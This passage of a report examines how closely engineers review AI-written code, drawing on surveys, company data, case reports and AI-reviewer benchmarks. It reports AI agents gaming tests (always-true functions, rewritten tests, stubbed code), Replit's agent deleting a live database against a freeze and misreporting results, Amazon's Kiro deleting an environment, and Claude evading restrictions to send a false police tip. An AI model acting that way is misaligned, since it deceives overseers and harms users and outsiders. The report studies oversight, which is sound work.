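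### The Faros figure and other company records

Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of records from 22,000 developers on the company's platform. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Faros AI sells software for managing engineering teams that use AI, so the company stands to gain if managers believe AI is straining their review process.

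The report's best-known finding is a 31.3% increase in pull requests merged without review by either a person or an AI. People often misquote this figure as the share of pull requests merged without review, which the report does not give. If 10% had gone unreviewed at first, a 31.3% increase would bring that to about 13%.

Even that may be too high, because the report does not make clear whether the number of unreviewed pull requests or their share rose by 31.3%. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%, so if the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed pull requests per developer, their share rose by only about 13%, from 10% to 11.3% in the same example.

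Two other figures in the report are hard to reconcile. Incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, but monthly incidents rose by only 57.9%. Both can be true of the same teams only if their number of pull requests fell by more than half. The figures may come from different sets of companies, since Faros AI required data from only six companies for each measure. Faros AI also reported only statistically significant correlations, so the report leaves out measures that showed no clear link with AI use.

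The report's findings on scrutiny partly agree with those of Yu and colleagues. The median wait for a first review rose by 156.6%. Comments per pull request rose by 25%, but the average pull request grew by 51.3%, so there were about 17% fewer comments per changed line. Human comments per changed line probably fell further, because the total includes comments by AI reviewers, which went from reviewing none of the pull requests to reviewing a quarter of them.

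These results concern developers who use AI rather than agents that work alone, which opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests. In a company, an engineer may have an agent write a change and then submit it from her own account, so a search for agents' accounts would miss it.

### Why public projects may mislead about companies

Most public review records come from projects whose maintainers can ignore a contribution or close it without giving a reason, while an engineer in a company usually has to deal with her colleagues' work. Many public projects also have only one active maintainer, so nobody is available for an independent review, but a company can require a second person's approval.

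Figures from public repositories could therefore understate how much code companies review and how independent those reviews are. They could also overstate how closely companies examine code, because volunteers choose to review it, while an employee may approve it only because the system requires approval. Company reviews may also take place in a meeting or chat, leaving no record on the pull request.

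*Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech startup, supplements the company's merge records with a private survey of two engineers. The survey asked whether they read every changed line of agent-built pull requests and whether they know when an agent prepared a change submitted from someone else's account, since neither can be determined from approvals alone. If a company also recorded who assigned each change to the agent, it could distinguish independent approvals from those given by the person who requested the change.

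## Surveys and interviews: what engineers say they check

Researchers also ask engineers what they check. The answers cover things that logs and review records don't show, such as whether the engineers understood the code. But the answers depend on memory and honesty, and engineers may not know what they missed.

### Anthropic's engineers in August 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). Respondents estimated that they used Claude in an average of 59% of their daily work, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Because the question was about what they could delegate, the answers show how far people thought they could rely on Claude, not how much of its work they left unchecked. Respondents may also have interpreted "fully delegate"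 differently, some as no verification at all and others as allowing light oversight.

Interviewees tended to delegate tasks that were low-stakes, boring or easy to verify, and kept most design decisions for themselves. Many had started with simple tasks and moved on to harder ones. One compared this to Google Maps, which he had first used only on unfamiliar routes and now followed even on his daily commute. His trust may well be justified, but a driver who no longer compares the app's route with his own is no longer checking whether the app chose well.

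Some engineers feared losing the coding skills they need to supervise Claude. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because relying on Claude may erode those skills. One engineer worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to do the work alone. Another admitted to losing skills but expected to regain them if needed. Some occasionally worked without Claude to stay in practice. Engineers saw the risk, but the interviews do not show whether their skills had declined.

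Anthropic does not appear to have repeated its 2025 survey, and its staff now have much more capable models. The closest later study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. An employee who did nothing but supervise agents would have ten minutes for each hour they ran. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports another measure, which Anthropic published in September. Neither figure answers the 2025 survey question, but both make the survey's results a poor guide to how Anthropic's engineers work today.

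### Careful with code, less careful with actions

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. They recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast.

About half the developers (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to show that the two groups behave alike. If the true figure for the other developers is 67%, the confidence interval for the careful reviewers runs from about 45% to 74%.

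"At least one type" is also easy to meet, because the survey listed seven. Thirty-six percent often let agents use the internet or connected tools without a close look, which may be harmless. Fewer (21%) did the same for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported doing so more often than others for six of the seven types of action. The link with awareness remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve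 more actions. Another possible explanation is that some people tick more boxes on every question.

Under the economic checking rule, people should give agents less freedom where errors do more harm. Wu and colleagues found that the type of activity, such as testing or security work, explained only 2% of the variation in how much autonomy developers granted, while differences between developers explained 28%. This looks like habit rather than a response to risk, although the unexplained 70% could include developers who adjust autonomy to the task but disagree about which tasks are risky.

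Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% said that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produced. Both answers point to overload rather than habituation or justified trust, although developers may find it easier to admit being busy than careless.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% asked for more reliable work, 35% for a clearer view of what the agent was doing and why, 34% for firm limits on what it could do, and 19% for ways to undo or contain its mistakes. One developer wanted it to be difficult for an agent "to create a large, silent failure". Yet only 20% of those surveyed logged or audited agents' actions. The others may find existing logs too hard to read, or they may want the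 option to check even if they seldom use it.

### What supervising an agent consists of

Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised. The developers planned the task, monitored the agent or waited while it ran, and reviewed the result. If something was wrong, they sent the agent a correction or fixed the code themselves. Some then updated the agents' written instructions for later tasks.

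Park and colleagues started from the older theory of supervisory control, in which a person monitors the machine while it works. The main departure from that theory is that developers wait instead. One developer does other work during the wait and said that otherwise "I just watch YouTube." Waiting leaves more to check in the final review. Another developer explained that a plan can't capture everything he intends, and that he discovers the agent's guesses only when he reviews the result. The ticket shop's engineer would have to spot the ten-minute rule during that review.

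Some developers on Reddit said they try to catch such guesses earlier by telling the agent to question them about a feature before it writes any code. They keep answering until it has no more questions. An agent that asked what counts as a double charge would have exposed the ambiguity while it was still easy to resolve.

In their first 30 Reddit discussions, Park and colleagues found 366 excerpts about reviewing and 204 about planning, but only 73 about monitoring. This fits the idea that oversight is moving to the start and end of a task. But the researchers chose the discussions with the most content about supervision, so the sample leaves out developers who supervise too little to write about it. The 19 developers the researchers watched may also have been more attentive than usual because they were explaining their work to an audience.

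### How many say they check

Several industry surveys cover review more broadly. Kerner (2026) describes one in the VentureBeat article *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so benefits if human review looks inadequate.

In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organizations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written, but 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% work in organizations that use both kinds of review.

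The answers about understanding are more worrying. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. A reviewer who knows only that the ticket shop's change is meant to stop double charges would probably approve it. Few organizations would find out how often this happens, since only 22% of respondents said theirs tracked defects that reached production.

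LeadDev also ran a separate survey of 500 engineering leaders with Harness, a software company. Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026) reports that 57% still had a human review every line of AI-generated code. A fourth survey, Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), covers 1,149 software professionals who responded in October 2025. Sonar sells tools that check code automatically. The table compares the four surveys.

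| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 1,149 software professionals | They "completely agree" that they always check AI code before committing it | 48% |
| Wu and colleagues | 203 developers | They carefully review most or all agent-written code | 52% |
| Harness | 500 engineering leaders | A human reviews every line of AI code | 57% |
| LeadDev, sponsored by CodeRabbit | 377 engineers and leaders | Developers manually review most or all AI code | 82% |

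The highest figure comes from the least demanding question, under which even careless or partial review counts. The Harness figure is harder to believe because so many developers in Wu and colleagues' study said line-by-line review could not keep up. Leaders may be describing company policy rather than what reviewers do.

### Distrust and verification

Sonar (2026) announced its survey results under the headline "96% Don't Fully Trust Output, Yet Only 48% Verify It", which makes the gap look larger than the survey shows. The 96% are all the respondents who did not "completely agree" that they trust AI code to work correctly, including those who somewhat trust it. The 48% completely agreed that they *always* check such code before committing it (saving it to the project's history), and another 27% somewhat agreed.

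The size of the gap depends on how those 27% are counted. If only complete agreement counts as checking, at least 48% of respondents lacked full trust and did not always check. If partial agreement counts too, the minimum falls to 21%. Some of these respondents may have checked the code later, before merging it. So the survey shows that some people use code they doubt without always checking it first, but it doesn't show that half of developers skip verification.

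Sonar also asked whether AI had changed how people approach code quality. Thirty-six percent said they had become more rigorous in their reviews, and 12% said they had become less so. Kerner cites a survey by BairesDev, a software outsourcing firm, in which 67% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year earlier. They may not be reading it more closely, though. A developer who spends 50% more time reviewing twice as much AI code spends a quarter less time on each line.

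How much people change AI output might be a better measure of oversight than how much they trust it. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 employed US adults, conducted with Ipsos. Across ten kinds of work, including software design, people used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and largely redid 5%. Only 6% were used entirely unchanged, so people had usually at least opened the output. But they may have edited part of an output without reading the rest, or left it alone because it was good. The figures also combine all ten kinds of work, so they may not hold for engineers.

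### Why the answers may mislead

Engineers have reasons to describe themselves as careful, especially to an employer. The first item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the 2025 study, was the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledges that staff may therefore have exaggerated Claude's benefits. They may also have exaggerated how closely they supervised it. A wish to praise Claude would raise the share of work they said they could delegate, while a wish to seem careful would lower it, so the direction of bias in that figure is unclear.

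Wu and colleagues' survey was anonymous, which makes admissions easier. Social pressure would still tend to make people under-report approving code they don't understand, so the true share could be higher than half. But some people tend to agree with any statement a survey offers them, which could have inflated the reported share.

Honest respondents can also be wrong, because they can't report defects they didn't notice. Programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were usually confident in solutions that still contained a defect. A developer who says she reviews carefully may be describing her effort accurately and still be missing most silent defects.

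Companies that run surveys also influence who answers and which results get attention. Sonar invited members of its own online community to its survey, and people who use a code checker may care more about checking than most developers do. That would make the 48% too high, even though Sonar has a commercial interest in showing that developers verify too little. GitHub, which sells a coding agent, has the opposite interest. It reports from interviews that reviewers examined AI-written changes as closely as changes by other developers. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 7% said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI code in roughly the same way as others. Many paid more attention to whether the changes were unnecessarily large or complex.

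### What engineers expect to delegate next

Developers expect AI to write more of their code even though few of them fully trust it. In October 2025, Sonar's respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they committed that year. They expected this share to reach 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027. Even if they kept checking the same proportion of AI code, the unchecked share of all their code would grow. For a developer who leaves a quarter of her AI code unchecked, that share would rise from about 11% in 2025 to 16% in 2027.

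Delegation may already be ahead of that forecast. According to DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), developers at more than 400 companies estimated in the second quarter of 2026 that AI had written 51.9% of their code, up from 27.4% in the previous quarter's analysis. DX's definition is narrower than Sonar's because it excludes code that people substantially rewrote. But a jump this large in one quarter may partly reflect how people estimate. DX warns that developers may overstate their use of AI if they think it counts towards their performance, and may undercount the work of fully autonomous agents. In DX's pull request records, which don't rely on estimates, the median request grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026, giving reviewers 64% more to read each time.

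The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* covers an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 users. About 33% of users thought AI could handle 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60% to 90%, and 4% said their entire job. The share who said half or more could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 51%, so the figures don't fully support the title. Far more users expected AI to be able to handle at least 60% of their tasks within 12 months than thought it already could.

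These forecasts are about how much work AI will do, not how much of it people will check. The closest is Sonar's finding that the share of developers who value automated, rules-based code review is expected to rise from 60% to 68% over two years. Anthropic's staff questionnaire asked more directly how much work they would be able to fully delegate a year later, but the published report does not give their answers. That year ended in August 2026, so Anthropic could now compare those predictions with how much its engineers now delegate.

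## Case reports of delegation and of failures

A case report follows one project or accident from the first decisions to the consequences. It can show how a safeguard worked or failed, but not how often that happens. Suppose 1,000 firms let agents change live systems and ten of them have a serious failure. If journalists report all ten failures and firms publish accounts of 20 successes, a third of the published cases will be failures, although only 1% of the firms had one.

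Case reports are selective about both successes and failures. Many accounts of success come from companies that sell coding agents, while failures tend to become public when they are dramatic or affect outsiders. A less dramatic failure, such as a payment rule that loses a few customers' tickets each week, would probably go unreported.

### Two rewrites that nobody read in full

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude agents translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

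GitHub translated the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust more gradually. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the project, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before agents. The table combines Sumner's figures with GitHub figures from two 2026 articles, InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* and *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* from Engineer's Codex.

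| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Rust code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| How the code entered the project | One merge that added just over a million lines | 128 pull requests, one component at a time |
| Releases during the work | None of the new version | 135 |

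Sumner made the main design decisions himself. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the old structure, so that anyone who knew the Zig code would recognize the Rust. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, read the resulting guide, and tried it on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. For each change, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for faults in it. These reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning.

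Sumner also corrected the agents' process instead of individual lines of code. When he asked the agents to make the code compile, they began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify the workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. One instruction replaced many separate corrections, but this works only if an error recurs often enough for someone to notice the pattern.

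Sumner read many files side by side in both languages, but he could not have read everything, since reading a million lines in 11 days would mean about 64 lines a minute, day and night. He relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which worked on both versions because they were written in a third language. On one Linux system, they made almost 1.4 million checks. He confirmed that the tests were running, tried the program himself, and merged the change. He does not mention a second person reviewing all of it.

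The rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, faults that the old version did not have. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, but Rust leaves it out of released versions, so a feature worked for developers and sometimes broke for users. A person reading the code could easily have missed that too. Another regression came from a placeholder value that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. The tests and the AI reviewers let it through, but a comment beside the value described it as a stand-in, and a person who read that comment would have had good reason to ask about it.

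The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Claude Code has run on it since June 17, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch. That is good evidence that the rewrite worked, although nobody knows how many regressions remain undiscovered. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a similar project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests. Other firms may lack these.

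GitHub's approach kept more people involved. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, objects to the headline that one engineer and a team of agents did all the work, because Toub's colleagues reviewed it and built the parts that connect it to other programs. But Jovanović also writes that no human read all 800,000 lines. If the 128 pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged over 6,000 lines each, compared with the median of 72 that DX found across companies. GitHub also released a version about every 18 hours, so when something broke, engineers had relatively few recent changes to search.

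Rewrites are also unusually easy to check, because the new program can be compared with the old one, though Engineer's Codex notes that agents still miss behaviour hidden in the old system. A new feature has no earlier version to compare against. The ticket shop's agent had no existing definition of a double charge to copy, so more checks would not have helped unless one of them covered a customer who deliberately bought a second ticket.

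### A ban on human review

StrongDM, a security software company, goes further. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says that humans must neither write nor review code on the company's AI team, which he co-founded in July 2025. People describe what the software should do, and agents work on it until it passes the checks. Willison (2026), a programmer who had seen a demonstration, also says that no human on the team looks at the code.

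McCarthy's team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents found ways to cheat, such as passing a narrow test with a function that always returned "true" or rewriting the test to match their code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", descriptions of what a user wants to accomplish, and often stored them outside the code. It also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive, so that agents could run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real ones. An AI model judges the results, and the team measures the share of attempts that would probably satisfy the user.

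A high satisfaction rate can hide serious faults. If 99% of 10,000 simulated purchases satisfy the customer, the other 100 could involve minor problems, such as slow pages, or serious ones, such as lost tickets. People still have to decide which failures matter and think of scenarios that would expose them. McCarthy gives no figures on defects in released software, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how well its checks replace review. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), the policy reverses how society assigns responsibility for what software does.

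OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes Codex testing its own work in a similar loop. Codex reads a program's logs, fixes faults, restarts the program and tries it out as a user would. Single runs regularly last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep. Nobody can interrupt a run during those hours, so any human oversight has to come from instructions given beforehand or an inspection in the morning.

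### Review at Anthropic

At Anthropic, a person still approves each merge but decides how closely to read the change and may not read every line. *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026), written by an insider who helps build a coding tool, reports that an AI reviewer comments on nearly every pull request. Since AI review began, the share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%.

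Engineers mark less than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as wrong. This suggests that it raises few false alarms, although engineers may ignore bad comments without marking them. The figure doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses, but Anthropic also looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them. Those bugs had already got past the company's other checks, so catching a third is a real improvement.

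The AI reviewer may not catch enough bugs to offset the growth in the volume of code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If agents' code had as many serious bugs per line as code did in 2024, people caught the same share of them, and the AI reviewer then stopped a third of the rest, more than five times as many would still reach users. Bugs per line would have to fall by about 81% to keep that number constant. Better models may have achieved that, but people with eight times as much code to approve have probably also become less likely to catch each bug.

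Some bugs are easier to find by using a product than by reading its code. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, Orosz (March 2026) reported that claude.ai deleted the first words of his question if he began typing before the page finished loading. He says this affected every paying customer on every visit. Anthropic fixed it within three days of his public complaint. Orosz assumes that AI wrote much of the website, since it wrote about 80% of the company's code, but he did not trace this bug to an agent. Any employee who opened the page and typed quickly could have found the bug, so code review was not the only check that failed.

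### Whether engineers still need to read code

Osmani used to advise people to review every line of AI-written code. He now thinks each change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that careful human reading is only one way to review. How quickly a team can stop reading the code should depend on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo any failure the checks miss.

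He also warns against treating code review as only a way to find bugs. In a 2013 study at Microsoft, only 14% of 570 classified review comments concerned defects. The others included teaching, background information and suggestions for better approaches. An AI reviewer that found every bug would not by itself spread knowledge of the code through the team.

William Martin, another engineer, goes further in his own projects. In *Human PR Review Is Next* (2026), he adopts the rule "I will not read a line of this code". He admits that this isn't yet safe and that some bugs will ship. Instead of reading the code, he uses automated rules that block common faults, several AI models that review the change with different information, and a loop in which agents fix what the reviewers find. He doesn't read the tests either, but he writes the requirements and tries the finished program himself, because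 different models can still agree on the wrong thing if the requirements are wrong.

Martin mainly argues that human review was never as good as people remember, and that another AI review is cheap. He accepts that teams lose something when they stop reading the code, since review was how people learned it and kept up with each other's work. He hasn't worked out how to keep requirements accurate when agents work so fast, and he expects this to become the next bottleneck.

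Ewerlöf (2026) argues in *Coding is NOT solved* that people cannot be responsible for what they don't understand. When the AI fails, someone has to work out how the system behaves and repair it. An AI cannot be fined or imprisoned, so a person must remain accountable for its work. He makes exceptions for personal software, prototypes, throwaway automation whose results people can check, and software meant to cause harm. Most software that companies pay engineers to write, such as programs for hospitals or banks, can tolerate much less risk.

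Ewerlöf would spend more time understanding code whose failure would spread widely, and less where engineers can contain a fault and notice it quickly. Osmani also wants closer review of sensitive code, but the two disagree about whether a person can understand a program well enough by testing what it does.

Reading and testing catch different mistakes. If Martin ran the ticket shop, he might buy two tickets in a row and discover that the second had vanished, but only if he thought to try it. A person who read the code would see a ten-minute limit that nobody had asked for. That person might overlook a fault like Bun's misleading check, which a test of the released version could reveal. Ewerlöf's argument is strongest when applied to diagnosing failures. A firm could test it by comparing how long engineers take to explain outages in code that someone has read and in code that nobody has.

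An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly proposes a compromise in which engineers read every line of code that controls logins, permissions, payments or the deletion of data, and review only the design of less critical changes. Under this rule, someone would have read the ticket shop's payment change. By the article's test of understanding, engineers who take over 30 minutes to work out the cause of a failure when they review it no longer know their system well enough. However, one of the article's questions for choosing the level of review has the answer reversed. It assigns the strictest review to changes that the team can roll back automatically, but changes the team can't roll back need strict review more.

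### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his posts on X, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

Lemkin had the authority to stop the agent, but the freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent could still reach the live database. The instruction was what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a control in appearance only. He also found that the agent had invented data and misreported test results, so he had no reliable view of its work.

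He discovered the deletion soon afterwards, when he questioned the agent. It told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not make changes. Separating the databases is the stronger remedy, because it protects the data even if the agent ignores its instructions and the user is not watching.

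### Amazon's outages and its sign-off rule

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times, which Orosz quotes, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers could have withheld the access that made this possible. The length of the interruption does not show how quickly anyone noticed the mistake.

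Amazon publicly disputed that the AI was to blame. It attributed the interruption to a misconfigured role, which gave an engineer broader permissions than intended, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service in one region, and that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's are compatible, since the faulty permissions made the deletion possible and the agent chose to delete. Orosz also holds the engineer responsible, but adds that agents can do damage in ways developers don't expect. An engineer can usually trust a colleague with broad access to ask before deleting a live system, but she can't assume this of an agent, so she needs to limit its access.

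In March 2026, Amazon's shopping business called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. O'Reilly's article describes two outages of about six hours each within three days, and links them to AI-assisted code that shipped without proper checks. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors and described safeguards for the new tools as incomplete. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under discussion involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. If that is right, the outages are weak evidence about unread code, though they may show how AI can lead an engineer to make a bad change.

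The same note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. This restores independent review, but it could overload the senior staff. At 20 minutes per change, a senior engineer reviewing for five colleagues who each submit four changes a day would spend almost seven hours a day on approvals. The rule also assumes that inexperience is the main danger. At least by Amazon's account, the problem in the December case was how much the agent was allowed to do, and a senior engineer with the same permissions could have caused the same interruption.

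### A false police tip

People notice outages, but they may not notice an agent's other mistakes. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

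In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the tip was marked as spam. Anthropic controlled the model's access to the live internet and could have prevented the tip by withholding that access. It took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The spam label limited the harm but may also have made the mistake harder to discover, since people rarely investigate discarded messages. The police could not easily know that an AI had sent the message, and nothing failed at Anthropic that would have alerted its staff. Someone has to search the records of what the model did to find such an action, just as Uber's supervisors would have had to watch the recordings of their test drivers. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet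 access for all its internal evaluations.

These failures suggest that how quickly a failure is detected depends heavily on who feels its effects. Lemkin lost his own data and found out quickly. The police tip affected people outside the company, who had no reason to contact Anthropic. Detection at the ticket shop would fall in between, because customers would eventually complain, but the shop might at first take each missing ticket for an isolated mistake.

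### Boeing 737 MAX: delegation before AI

Organizations delegated engineering decisions long before AI agents existed, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how hard it can be to supervise the results. The FAA must approve new airliner designs in the United States, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of this work on its behalf. MCAS, the software behind the 737 MAX's two crashes, was meant to lower the plane's nose when it rose too high, but the software relied on a single sensor at a time.

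After flight tests in 2016, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The FAA staff who set pilot training requirements did not know about the increase, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the training. The FAA still had to approve the aircraft, but much of the real authority had passed to the people who understood the software.

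Boeing had a warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. The committee also cited an internal survey in which 39% of employees in this role perceived undue pressure. The employees who knew about the test knew enough to object, but objecting would have delayed their employer's schedule.

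More than two years passed between the expansion of MCAS and the first crash, in October 2018. The FAA then estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after a second crash in March 2019, which brought the death toll to 346. After the first crash, the agency had both the power to act and a reason to use it, so better information alone would not have been enough.

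The comparison with coding agents is limited because an agent does not fear for its career, though the engineer who approves its work may if her employer rewards speed. The expansion of MCAS also illustrates a risk of approving plans instead of finished work. If an engineer approves a two-minute limit for double charges and the agent later extends it to ten minutes, her approval no longer covers what the shop will release. A team can reduce this risk by requiring new approval whenever an agent changes an assumption behind the first approval.

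The FAA later took back some decisions. In November 2019 it decided that it alone would certify each new 737 MAX as safe to fly, a task it had shared with Boeing. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who act on its behalf and restricted what it could delegate on new safety-critical features. Taking back such decisions requires engineers and inspectors who can still make them. That would be a problem for a software firm whose staff had stopped reading code.

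In September 2025, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume certifying some individual aircraft, with the company and the agency doing the work in alternate weeks. If the FAA's inspectors consistently find more faults than Boeing's on similar aircraft, delegation is probably weakening the check. A software team could make a similar comparison by letting an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes in alternate weeks and tracing later faults to the week each change was approved.

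## Tests of automated checks that replace human reading

If people stop reading agents' code, an automated check may still catch the errors they would have caught. In LeadDev's survey, 47% said their organizations already relied on coding agents to review their own code. How well a check replaces a reader depends on how many errors it misses, how much good work it rejects, and whether it tests for the right requirement. Even a perfect check of the wrong requirement would let the ticket shop's faulty rule through.

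### AI reviewers and known bugs

Measuring an AI reviewer's catch rate requires code changes with known bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* collected 1,000 such changes from the history of 98 public projects. A human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the merge in about half of them, and people found it only later in the rest. The AI reviewers could explore each project as it stood at the time, and nobody told them the change contained a bug. A bug counted as caught if it was among a reviewer's top five findings.

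The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs, for about $3 and ten minutes per change. A model from five months earlier caught 47.7%. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, so it would have prevented many real failures. Human reviewers caught 50%, but that figure mostly reflects how the researchers assembled the sample. The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody has found, so the true catch rates of Opus 5 and the human reviewers could be lower.

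AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from two large private repositories than on the public projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. The models had not seen the private code in training, but they may have seen some of the public bugs and their fixes. Most engineers work on private code, so the lower results are probably a better guide for companies.

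The benchmark did not measure false alarms. Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both missed bugs and false alarms. In that study, three newer Claude models reviewed 90 agent-written fixes for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer to check changes, though the results are not favorable to such reviewers.

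*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly older models on 174 changes, each with one known defect. The table compares the three studies' results.

| AI reviewer | Study | Known bugs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | 72% | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | Shen and colleagues | 55% | Rejected 6% of correct fixes |
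| Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | Shen and colleagues | 49% | Rejected 11% of correct fixes |
| GPT-5-mini, revising its own review | Pereira and colleagues | 34% | Not measured per change |
| Gemini Code Assist | Pereira and colleagues | 8% | 22% of comments not useful |

Much of the gap between 72% and 34% seems to come from differences in the models tested and the kinds of bug. The larger study also tested GPT-5-mini, which caught 33% of the bugs that people had found only after the merge. That is close to its score in CR-Bench-v2, whose defects had also escaped the original review.

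Most of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it missed 92% of the known defects, so a team should not judge an AI reviewer by its comments alone.

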